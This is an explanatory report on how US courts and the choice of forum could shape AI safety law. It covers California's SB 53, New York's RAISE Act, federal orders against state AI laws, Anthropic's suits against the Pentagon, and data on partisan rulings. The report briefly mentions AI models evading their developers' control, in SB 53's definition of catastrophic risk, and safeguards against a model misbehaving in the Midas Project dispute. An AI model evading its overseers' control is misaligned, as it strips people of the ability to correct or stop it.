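# How the choice of court could shape US AI safety law

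## What AI safety law is at stake, and how does it end up before a judge?

Most US law on the safety of advanced AI comes from a few states. As of December 2026, Congress has passed no general statute on the subject, but California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law regulating the companies that train the most capable models. The White House opposes such laws, and since the summer of 2026 it has run its own review of new models, which is largely unpublished.

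Companies and people affected by these measures can challenge them in court, and a single federal trial judge can suspend a state law or a federal policy long before a final ruling. The party that sues can often choose among several courts. Lawyers call this forum shopping when the party picks the court it expects to be friendliest. Whether the choice could shape AI safety law depends partly on what the law requires and who can challenge it.

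### The state laws

California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on September 29, 2025. It took effect in January 2026. Under the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, coverage depends on computing power and revenue. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started training such a model. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

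A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety plan, which the act calls a frontier AI framework. The plan must cover, among other things, how the company decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it uses outside assessors, and how it keeps people from stealing the model's weights, the trained numbers that make the model work. With each new model, the company must publish a transparency report that includes summaries of its risk assessments. About every three months, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally. Any frontier developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

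Under SB 53, a company writes a safety plan, and the state can punish it for breaking the plan or lying about it. The law sets no safety standard of its own and doesn't let the state block a model's release.

The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

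- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

This does not cover a biased hiring tool or a crash in a company's share price, which the act expressly excludes from property damage.

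Only the state attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to large developers, so smaller frontier developers have some duties under the act but face no fine for breaking them. In February 2026, in the first public accusation under the act, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated this coding model "high" risk for cybersecurity, and the Midas Project argued that the rating triggered extra safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously over long periods, though it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project had no right to sue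 under SB 53, and the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can themselves sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger. An injunction they win stays in force while the developer appeals.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's definitions almost word for word, including the thresholds for computing power and revenue, but it is stricter in several places. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours,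 and penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, and a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement there and paying a share of the office's costs. This requirement is the closest either state's law comes to a license. New York also rules out private lawsuits, so enforcement again depends on officials. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported.

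Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, which neither California nor New York requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit requirement does not apply until 2028 (Latham & Watkins, 2026). In September 2026, California Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

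Colorado's 2024 AI Act aimed at algorithmic discrimination, meaning biased automated decisions about things like jobs and housing. In May 2026, weeks before the act was due to take effect, the state repealed it and replaced it with a lighter law, as Alston & Bird's *State of the (Artificial) Union* (2026) recounts. From January 2027, businesses must disclose when they use automated technology in important decisions, explain its role within 30 days if the outcome goes against someone, and offer an appeal to a human where commercially reasonable. Neither law concerns catastrophes, but Colorado matters here because the federal campaign against state AI laws singled it out, and because a ruling on one state's AI law supplies arguments against the others.

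### The federal side

The federal government has no equivalent statute. Congress had stalled on AI regulation by June 2026, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News. That month a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft bill. It would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Key members of both parties attacked the draft.

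The federal government has an informal review instead. On June 2, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on AI security. The order has the Treasury and two security agencies devise a classified test of a model's hacking abilities, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Developers of models above a certain threshold may then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model.

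Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) makes the arrangement look less voluntary. The nonprofit watchdog filed it in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., on September 1, alleging that on June 12 the Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a directive under export-control powers that had never been used to control access to an AI model. Anthropic suspended worldwide public access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, within ninety minutes. The department lifted the controls on June 30. On August 3 a White House official told reporters that the review framework was finished but declined to say what was in it.

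Protect Democracy asked for the framework's text and legal basis under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal agencies' records, and sued when the agencies did not produce them. On October 30 the government answered that it had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and would release none of them, according to *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a summary of the government's letter by the small news site Bot Mutiny. One of the records is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

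Protect Democracy wrote in its complaint that "courts cannot review action they cannot identify." The states published their rules, so anyone looking for something to challenge can read them. The federal program may well have more power over what gets released, but it is much harder to bring before a judge.

### The order against state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an order titled "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". Its stated aim, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), is a "minimally burdensome national standard" instead of "50 discordant State ones". The order directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with that aim. The task force can argue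 that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt (displace) it, or that it is otherwise unlawful in the attorney general's judgment.

The order also told the Commerce Department to list objectionable state laws, and states with such laws risked losing federal broadband money. It told the Federal Trade Commission to explain how the agency's ban on deceptive practices might override state rules. Alston & Bird note exceptions for children's safety, data center construction and government procurement. In the order's text, those exceptions limit the bill that Trump asked aides to draft for Congress, but they do not restrict which laws the task force can target.

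None of this cancels a state law. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause ranks the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above state law, but not executive orders, which are the president's instructions to people who work for the president. A federal agency's regulation can displace state law, but only if Congress gave the agency the power to make it. *The Coming AI Preemption War*, an analysis by the law firm Manatt, makes the same point and advises companies to keep complying with state rules in the meantime. Withholding money would not settle the matter either. Manatt's lawyers expect states to sue, relying on *NFIB v. Sebelius*, a 2012 Supreme Court ruling that stopped Congress from threatening to cut off states' existing Medicaid funds.

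So the Justice Department has to do what a company would do, which is persuade a judge.

### How a case travels

A federal case starts in one of 94 district courts, usually before one judge. Venue rules limit where a plaintiff can sue, but they often leave more than one district to choose from. The losing side can appeal to a regional court of appeals, where three judges normally hear the case. California is in the Ninth Circuit, New York in the Second, Illinois in the Seventh and Colorado in the Tenth. The side that loses the appeal can ask the Supreme Court to review the case, but the Court chooses its cases and takes only a small fraction of those it is asked to hear.

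A district judge's opinion binds no other judge, while a ruling by a court of appeals binds every federal district court in its region but none outside it. Because the New York and Illinois laws are so similar to California's, the Ninth Circuit could uphold a reporting duty while the Seventh struck down a near copy of it. Both rulings would stand until the Supreme Court chose to step in.

Each state also has its own trial courts, appeals courts and supreme court. An enforcement case by California's attorney general would normally begin in a state trial court, where the company could raise the US Constitution as a defense. The US Supreme Court can review a state court's answer to a federal question, but the state's highest court has final authority over what state law means. Injury suits against AI developers, such as the negligence claims a shooting victim's family has brought against a chatbot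 company, also rest mostly on state law.

A company can challenge a law before being fined under it by suing the official who would enforce it and asking a federal judge to block enforcement. Most legal fights over new state laws begin this way.

### Who may sue, and the order that comes early

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court order could remedy. In August 2026 the Supreme Court threw out, by six votes to three, a suit by states over new mail-in ballot rules because the states lacked standing. The Court held that the disputed sections neither required nor forbade anything "of anyone outside the executive branch" (Otto, 2026, *SCOTUS tosses one of two injunctions against Trump USPS mail-in ballot rules*). The December 2025 order on AI also consists of instructions to federal officials, so a state that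 wanted to challenge it would probably have to wait until an agency sued or withheld money.

Protect Democracy, for example, has standing in its suit because it asked for records, a statute entitles it to a proper answer, and it says it did not get one, which is an injury a judge can fix. The group would have had a much harder time showing standing if it had sued over the model review itself, because it trains no models and has no releases for the government to hold up.

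On the day it sued, Protect Democracy also asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that forbids or requires something while the case is still going on. Under the test the Supreme Court set out in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a plaintiff has to show four things:

1. It is likely to win the case in the end.
2. It is likely to suffer irreparable harm, the kind that a later victory could not undo, if the judge does nothing now.
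3. The balance of hardships between the two sides tips its way.
4. An injunction is in the public interest.

Protect Democracy argued that it was likely to succeed because the agencies had not responded. On irreparable harm, it argued that the value of the records "is measured in weeks", because new models kept passing through the secret review and Congress had to decide, possibly by September 30, whether to renew legal protections on which a related federal program depends. On hardship, the court would weigh the agencies' extra work against the group's loss of timely information. The group also argued that releasing the records would serve the public interest, because Congress and the public could not oversee rules they had not seen. The government has since invoked national security for some of the records, which bears on both the group's likelihood of success and the public interest. It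 gave its answer after September 30, and as of early November Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's reasons for withholding the records.

A preliminary injunction is temporary but can last a year or more. Frontier developers replace their models every few months, so a state that lost at this stage could see several generations of models released before it got to defend its law at trial. A company that wants to avoid complying with the New York or Illinois law from the first day needs a judge to act before January 1, 2027.

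### The arguments against AI laws

The dispute over who is likely to win these cases is mostly about four constitutional theories. Manatt's lawyers discuss three of them (free speech, interstate commerce and preemption) and consider none of the arguments frivolous or close to settled.

Under the free speech theory, the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to ban it, so a state needs a strong justification to require a safety report or regulate what a model may output. States reply that they are regulating conduct and that any effect on speech is incidental. Challengers have a good reason to lead with this theory, because the Supreme Court has treated even a brief loss of First Amendment freedoms as irreparable harm. A plaintiff who is likely to win on speech has therefore usually also met the second part of the test.

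Under the interstate commerce theory, the Constitution leaves trade between states to Congress, so a state may not burden it excessively. A state AI law might do so because no one can train a model separately for each state, and New York's law covers any frontier model that operates even partly in New York. But judges weigh the burden against the law's local benefits, a test that requires a lot of evidence and often favors the state. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states.

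Preemption requires a valid federal law that conflicts with the state's, and there is little federal law on AI safety. SB 53 also has a clause making it inapplicable wherever federal law preempts it. Manatt's lawyers expect the Justice Department to argue instead that thresholds based on computing power intrude on national security and industrial policy, which are federal matters.

Companies can add other claims. For example, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has argued that a California law on disclosing training data takes its trade secrets without compensation. LawAI, a legal research group, has analyzed this claim.

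Under the vagueness theory, a law violates due process if an ordinary person cannot tell what it forbids. A challenger to SB 53 could point to phrases like "materially contribute." The law has an unusual defense, though, because developers write much of the text they must obey. OpenAI, for example, wrote the safety framework whose wording it called ambiguous.

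## How far can a plaintiff choose the judge?

How much choice a company has over where to file depends mostly on whom it sues. With rare exceptions, a challenge to a state law goes to the federal courts in that state. A challenge to a federal agency can go to almost any district in the country, unless Congress has picked the court. The district's own rules then determine whether the judge is assigned at random or the plaintiff knows who it will be before filing.

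The Congressional Research Service (2024), Congress's research office, notes in a guide to forum shopping that a plaintiff must satisfy the rules on jurisdiction (a court's power to rule on a matter) as well as those on venue.

### Suing a state

Under the general venue rule, *Sec. 1391* of the federal judicial code, a plaintiff may file in a district where any defendant resides, as long as all the defendants reside in that state, or where a substantial part of the events happened. A company challenging SB 53 would sue California's attorney general, because only the attorney general can seek the law's penalties. Its case would therefore go to one of California's four federal districts, and an appeal would go to the Ninth Circuit. The Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force has to follow the same rule when it sues a state.

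The choice among the four districts can still matter. Gun-rights groups, for example, have won a string of rulings against California's firearm laws from one federal judge in San Diego, Roger Benitez. That district, like many others, tends to send a new case to the judge who already has a related one, so plaintiffs who are assigned a favorable judge once can get the same judge in later lawsuits. The judge assigned an early SB 53 case could likewise get the follow-up cases in that district.

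New York has four federal districts and Illinois has three, but a company that has to obey all three frontier laws has a bigger choice, which is which law to challenge first. Since the laws share much of their text, the company could start with the one in the circuit it likes best and then cite the ruling in other circuits. Judges there wouldn't have to follow it, but the first appellate opinion on a new kind of law tends to influence later ones.

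Suing a state official outside the official's own state is hard, because a court in Texas, for example, usually has no power over an official in Sacramento. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, allowed such a suit in 2020. New Jersey's attorney general had sent a cease-and-desist letter to Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for 3D-printed guns, and the court held that the letter was enough to let the company sue the attorney general in Texas. A state official who sent a similar letter to an AI developer in Texas would also risk being sued there.

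### Suing a federal agency

The rule for federal defendants is much looser. Section 1391(e) lets someone suing a federal agency or official file where a defendant resides, where a substantial part of the events happened, or, unless the case concerns land, where the plaintiff resides. Washington, D.C., and the plaintiff's home district are therefore nearly always available.

Most courts require only one of several plaintiffs to live in the district. A trade association legally resides only where it has its main office, but it can find a member in the district it wants and name that member as a second plaintiff. When the US Chamber of Commerce and several banking groups challenged a federal cap on credit card late fees in March 2024, they sued in Fort Worth, Texas, with the Fort Worth Chamber of Commerce among the plaintiffs. States can also choose among districts, because courts have generally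 treated a state as a resident of every district inside its borders. Texas and California, for example, can each sue a federal agency in any of their four districts.

If a federal agency made the review of new AI models compulsory, OpenAI or Anthropic could sue in San Francisco or Washington. An association of businesses that build products on those models could sue almost anywhere it had a member that the rule harmed.

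Forum shopping works best against federal policy, but most of the written law on AI safety comes from states. A plaintiff challenging a federal AI rule can file in most of the country, while one challenging California's SB 53 can choose among only four federal districts, all under the same appeals court.

### From the courthouse to the judge

Congress leaves the assignment of cases to the courts. Under section 137 of the judicial code, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Division of business among district judges*, a court with more than one judge divides its work by its own rules and orders, and the chief judge is responsible for making sure people follow them. Most of the 94 districts use some kind of random draw, according to US Courts, the judiciary's website.

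The random draw that assigns a judge may cover a whole district or only one division of it. The Northern District of Texas has seven divisions, spread from Dallas to Amarillo and Lubbock. Without them, lawyers and parties in remote towns would have to drive up to six hours to Dallas, according to the think tank Brookings. In the Fort Worth division, a court order had three judges share the cases by random draw. If a division has only one judge, a draw limited to that division always picks that judge.

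In the newsletter post *The Growing Abuse of Single-Judge Divisions*, law professor Steve Vladeck reported that a single judge heard every new civil case in eight of Texas's 27 federal court divisions. Anyone who filed in Amarillo was certain to get Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk. The count is a few years old, and courts can change their assignment orders at any time, so a plaintiff would have to check the current ones.

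Texas used this system heavily against the Biden administration. Local rules let the state file in a division of its choice and so, in some cases, pick the specific judge, according to Mead's *Ending Judge-Shopping in Cases Challenging Federal Law*. Private groups did it too. The Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine, an anti-abortion medical group, incorporated in Amarillo in August 2022 and sued there three months later over the federal approval of the abortion drug mifepristone.

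In March 2024 the Judicial Conference, which sets policy for the federal courts, recommended that districts assign cases seeking to block a state or federal policy randomly among all their judges. Critics objected that section 137 leaves assignment to each court, and the conference's committee soon explained that the recommendation was guidance, not a mandate, as ABA Journal's *U.S. courts clarify policy limiting 'judge shopping'* reported. The Northern District of Texas declined to adopt the recommendation.

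In *Single-Minded Criticism of Single Judge Divisions* (2025), Mitch McConnell, a Republican senator from Kentucky, defended the Texas court's refusal and argued that Democrats were attacking single-judge divisions because they disliked the rulings from Texas. His argument has some merit. Since January 2025, opponents of the Trump administration have filed many of their cases in Boston, San Francisco and Seattle, where most judges are Democratic appointees, and Democrats have complained much less about that. But Boston assigns judges at random, so a plaintiff there might still get a skeptical one, while an Amarillo plaintiff knew exactly who would hear the case.

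### What the odds look like

If a district assigns cases at random among 12 judges, and 3 of them would be sympathetic to a particular challenge, a plaintiff who files once has a 25% chance of getting a sympathetic judge. Filing two cases that are assigned independently raises the chance of getting at least one sympathetic judge to about 44%, because the chance of getting none is 9/12 × 9/12, or about 56%.

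| Filing | Chance of at least one sympathetic judge |
|---|---|
| One case in a division where a sympathetic judge sits alone | 100% |
| One case, 3 of 12 judges sympathetic | 25% |
| Two cases, 3 of 12 sympathetic in each court | 44% |
| Five cases, 3 of 12 sympathetic in each court | 76% |
| One case, 10 of 12 judges sympathetic | 83% |

A plaintiff can't get a different judge just by filing the same case again in the same courthouse. Judges dismiss duplicate cases, many local rules send a refiled case back to the original judge, and lawyers who drop a suit to escape a judge risk sanctions. But allied plaintiffs with separate injuries can each file in a different district, and this is common in challenges to federal policy. The government then has to win every case to keep its policy fully in force. A single win helps the challengers more when the judge's order protects more people, but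 in 2025 the Supreme Court limited how many people such an order can protect.

The table also shows that random assignment only partly limits judge shopping, because a plaintiff who picks a district where 10 of 12 judges are friendly does nearly as well as one who picks a single-judge division.

To choose a sympathetic judge, lawyers need to predict which judges will be sympathetic. They have decades of rulings to go on for guns or abortion but almost none for AI safety laws, so for now the choice is partly a guess. A judge's views on regulation in general may be a poor guide. The party of the president who appointed the judge may not help much either, since Republicans in Washington want to block state AI laws that some Republican states have defended.

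### When Congress picks the court

Under many statutes, a challenge to an agency's decision goes straight to a court of appeals as a petition for review. Congress often still leaves a choice of circuit. For example, a company challenging a federal decision on transporting hazardous materials has 60 days to file in either the D.C. Circuit or the circuit where it resides or has its main place of business (OpenJurist, *49 USC 5127*).

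When challengers file in at least two circuits within ten days of the agency's order, section 2112 of the judicial code requires a panel of federal judges to pick one of those circuits at random, and that court hears all the petitions. Each circuit gets one entry, however many petitions it has received. Ten companies filing in the Fifth Circuit therefore have no better chance of ending up there than one company would. An opponent who files in a different circuit can cut that chance in half.

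In November 2021, this lottery decided which circuit would hear challenges to a federal rule requiring large employers to have their workers vaccinated against Covid-19 or tested. Challengers filed in all 12 regional circuits. Some were unions that wanted a stronger rule, and their petitions put more circuits in the draw. The Fifth Circuit had already blocked the rule when the lottery picked the Sixth Circuit, which lifted the block. The Supreme Court blocked the rule again in January 2022.

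An AI case could be assigned by such a lottery. President Trump's December 2025 order also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Challenges to the commission's orders generally go straight to a court of appeals, either the D.C. Circuit or the challenger's home circuit. If the commission adopted a standard, California could petition in the Ninth Circuit and a Texas company in the Fifth, and a random draw would decide which court ruled on whether the standard preempted SB 53.

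Congress can also reserve national questions for a single court, and the Supreme Court enforced such a clause in *EPA v. Calumet Shreveport Refining* on June 18, 2025. Under the Clean Air Act, challenges to nationwide actions by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) go to the D.C. Circuit, and challenges to local or regional ones go to the circuit for that area. But a challenge to a local action also goes to the D.C. Circuit if the action rests on "a determination of nationwide scope or effect".

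The EPA had refused more than 100 requests from small refineries for exemptions from a renewable fuel rule. Some refineries sued in the Fifth Circuit, which kept the cases and threw out the refusals. Other circuits had sent similar cases to the D.C. Circuit, and the Supreme Court ruled 7 to 2 that the Fifth Circuit should have done the same. Each refusal was a local action because it concerned one refinery. But the EPA had based all of them mainly on the same reading of the law and the same economic analysis, which applied nationwide, so the cases belonged in the D.C. Circuit.

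Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, dissented, arguing that the statute does not require the EPA to make a nationwide determination before it acts on one refinery's request. On the same day, the Court sent a dispute over the EPA's rejection of Oklahoma's and Utah's air pollution plans to a regional circuit because the agency's reasons in that case were mostly about the individual states. The reasons an agency gives for its action can therefore determine which court reviews it.

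### What can undo the choice

The most obvious remedy for judge shopping is to transfer the case to another district, which a judge may do for the convenience of the parties and witnesses and in the interest of justice. This has done little. The Department of Justice told the committee that drafts the federal civil rules that judges had denied every transfer motion it filed in cases where neither the parties nor the events had any connection to the place of filing.

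The credit card case shows that a judge's willingness to transfer a lawsuit may not be enough to move it. Judge Mark Pittman in Fort Worth ordered the case moved to Washington, writing that "venue is not a continental breakfast". The Fifth Circuit undid the transfer. Pittman tried again two months later, and the Fifth Circuit undid that transfer too.

Standing, the requirement of a concrete injury, is a stronger limit but often takes effect slowly. In the mifepristone case, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in June 2024 that the doctors had no standing, 19 months after the case began. A judge can also find that a plaintiff included mainly to justify the choice of court lacks standing. In October 2024 a federal judge in Georgia found that Georgia had no standing in a suit by several Republican states over student debt relief. Without Georgia, the case could not stay in that court, so the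 judge sent it to Missouri, whose standing was stronger. A judge there blocked the relief plan the next day.

The Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute for challenging federal agencies, generally allows a suit only over final agency action, meaning the agency has finished making its decision and the decision has legal consequences. A truly voluntary review of AI models might never produce such a decision. The Commerce Department's June 2026 directive to Anthropic had immediate consequences, but the department relied on export-control powers, and Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from review under the act. A developer could still bring a constitutional claim.

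### Anthropic's two lawsuits

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, is the clearest AI example so far of how these rules work. Most of the facts below come from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It believed that Claude could not yet conduct such warfare reliably, and that existing law did not yet account for the surveillance AI makes possible. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. It refused. That afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's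 technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

On March 4 Anthropic received two letters designating it a supply chain risk. One relied on section 3252 of the military code (title 10) and the other on section 4713 of the procurement code (title 41), as the law firm Wiley explained in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The statutes overlap, but they lead to different courts. Section 3252 has no special venue rule, so Anthropic could sue in San Francisco, where it is based. Under the procurement law's text on GovInfo, a company can challenge a section 4713 action only by petitioning the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, and only the Supreme Court can review that court's decision.

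Anthropic filed in both courts on March 9. The San Francisco case went to Judge Rita Lin, a Biden appointee. The district assigns civil cases at random, so Anthropic chose the court but not the judge. Seventeen days later, Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the section 3252 designation, the president's directive and Hegseth's ban on contractors. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

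The D.C. Circuit was less receptive. On April 8, Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case went on, but agreed to hear the case quickly (*Order*, 2026). They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with how the military obtains AI during an armed conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the argument on May 19, Anthropic's lawyer said that Hegseth had to look for less intrusive measures first, and that the government could decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, as Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported.

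Lin reached a final judgment first, on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company due process. She also found that the government had misused section 3252, which concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage military systems. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo, and by the time Lin ruled, it had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin decided that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction and to have the designation and the contractor ban canceled. Her ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic.

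Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his powers. Five agencies, including the Commerce Department and NASA, lost on free speech but won on one statutory claim because the record did not show that they had made a final decision to drop Claude.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way, by two votes to one. Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the procurement law or the Constitution. Both are Trump appointees. Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented.

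The two rulings do not prove that the choice of court determined the outcome, because the statutes differ and Lin relied heavily on the wording of section 3252 and on Hegseth's contractor ban, which no statute authorized. But the courts also disagreed on the constitutional claims, where the facts were largely the same. Neither ruling binds the other court, so Anthropic has a judgment in its favor on one designation while the other remains in force.

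Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13, and the request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases is a small sample, but the panel's split makes a rehearing more plausible.

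The dispute bears directly on AI safety, since the government penalized a developer that refused to remove two limits on how the military could use its model. It also shows that a defendant can influence the choice of court. An official who wanted to keep the next such case out of a developer's home court could use section 4713 alone, and the developer would have to bring its challenge in Washington. Nothing in Lin's account suggests that Hegseth picked the statutes with judges in mind.

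## Does the choice of court change the result?

The choice of court often changes the result, though probably less than raw win counts suggest, and more on appeal than before a trial judge. The effect is hard to measure because two courts almost never decide the same case. Even Anthropic's two lawsuits, which grew out of one dispute, depended on different statutes. Researchers have mostly worked around this by counting which judges blocked which policies, or by tracking where plaintiffs file when the filing rules change. AI safety law is too new for such a record, so the evidence comes from fields such as immigration, patents and social media.

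### Who blocks a president's policies

The best-known numbers concern universal injunctions, court orders that protect everyone from a policy and not only the people who sued. For *District Court Reform* (2024), student editors of the Harvard Law Review counted 127 such injunctions since 1963, including 96 against policies adopted under the four presidents from George W. Bush to Joe Biden. They started from a Justice Department list that ran to February 2020, then searched legal databases and news reports for later orders.

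| President whose policy a judge blocked | Universal injunctions | Issued by the other party's appointees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Barack Obama | 12 | 7 | 58% |
| Donald Trump (first term) | 64 | 59 | 92% |
| Joe Biden (first three years) | 14 | 14 | 100% |
| Total | 96 | 83 | 86% |

The orders also came from a small number of courts. Federal judges in Texas issued 7 of the 12 injunctions against Obama's policies and 6 of the 14 against Biden's. The Northern District of California issued 15 of the 64 against Trump's.

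Some judges may rule for their own side, but the table doesn't prove it, because it would look much the same if no judge were biased. Suppose plaintiffs bring 90 out of 100 cases before the other party's appointees, and every judge grants half of the requests. The other party's appointees would then issue 45 of the 50 injunctions, or 90%. The students counted only the injunctions that judges granted, so their data can't show how often judges of either party refused one.

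Executive Functions' *Problems With Universal Injunctions Against Trump's Program?* raises the same objection and also argues that a president who issues more unlawful orders will lose more often, whoever the judges are.

Some direct evidence suggests that filing choices explain part of the skew. According to Lawfare, a site on law and national security, 16 of the 25 universal injunctions in the first 100 days of Trump's second term came from the district courts in Maryland, Washington, D.C., and Massachusetts. Democratic presidents had appointed 90%, 73% and 100% of the active judges there, respectively, so even a randomly assigned judge was usually a Democratic appointee.

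The totals also depend on definitions. Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) counts 86 cases for Trump's first term and 28 for Biden's presidency. These totals differ from the students' partly because the research service includes temporary restraining orders, which are short emergency orders. The students also left out vacatur, in which a judge cancels an agency's action. They noticed that under Biden some judges vacated policies when the plaintiffs had asked for an injunction, so the low number for Biden understates how often judges stopped the administration's policies.

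### Why win rates mislead

Above the Law's *Rule by Lawsuit* (2025) covers 274 challenges to Trump's executive orders that had reached a clear outcome, win or loss, by mid-2025. In 232 of them, about 85%, judges blocked at least part of the order or the agency action based on it. Trump's appointees upheld the orders more often than most other judges did, though they still blocked more than they upheld. Party made a small difference, but the weakness of many of the orders seems to have mattered more.

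But an 85% loss rate isn't a neutral measure of the orders either, because the plaintiffs chose which ones to attack and where. This selection problem can bias the numbers in either direction. Lawyers who want a strong precedent may save their best case for a friendly court, and that court's win rate will then be high partly because the cases were good. Or they may bring a weak case there because no other judge would entertain it, and the win rate could then look ordinary even though the judge was unusually sympathetic.

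To get around this, a researcher needs similar cases to go to different judges for reasons unrelated to the cases' strength, as happens under random assignment.

### Appeals panels

Appeals courts generally assign judges to three-judge panels at random, so a panel's makeup is unrelated to the merits of the case. In a study published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, economists compared panels of different makeup and found that they were more likely to uphold a trial judge appointed by a president of their own party, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trial Court Reversals Track Party of Judges in Cases, Study Says* (2024).

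The effect has grown. Washington Square News (2024), New York University's student newspaper, reported that in rulings since 2000, a panel was more likely to reverse a Republican-appointed trial judge by 13.4 percentage points if it had three Democratic appointees, 6.7 points if it had two, and 2.5 points if it had one. Dehejia, one of the researchers, told the newspaper that the pattern held even in cases with no obvious ideological side.

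A 13-point effect is large for a legal system that promises equal treatment, but it also means most appeals would come out the same way before any panel. The study covers only precedential decisions, which courts publish as binding on later cases. The gap might be smaller in routine appeals, which usually end in unpublished rulings.

Party matters far more in fights over a president's own program. ABA Journal's *Trump's appellate judge appointees have voted overwhelmingly in his favor* (2026) summarizes a New York Times analysis of more than 500 orders from 2025 on Trump's agenda. Trump's appointees to the appeals courts voted to let his policies take effect 133 times and against them 12 times. Appeals judges appointed by other Republican presidents supported the policies less often, as did Trump's appointees to the trial courts.

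Grouping judges by party can also hide large differences. The law professor Daniel Klerman found that in immigration cases, judges appointed by Trump were twice as likely to uphold Trump administration policies as judges appointed by other Republican presidents. Nearly all of that difference came from Trump appointees aged 55 or under, who were more than three times as likely to uphold the policies. Those over 55 voted much like other judges, including Democratic appointees. Klerman suggests that the younger judges may be "auditioning" for promotion, but they may simply hold different views.

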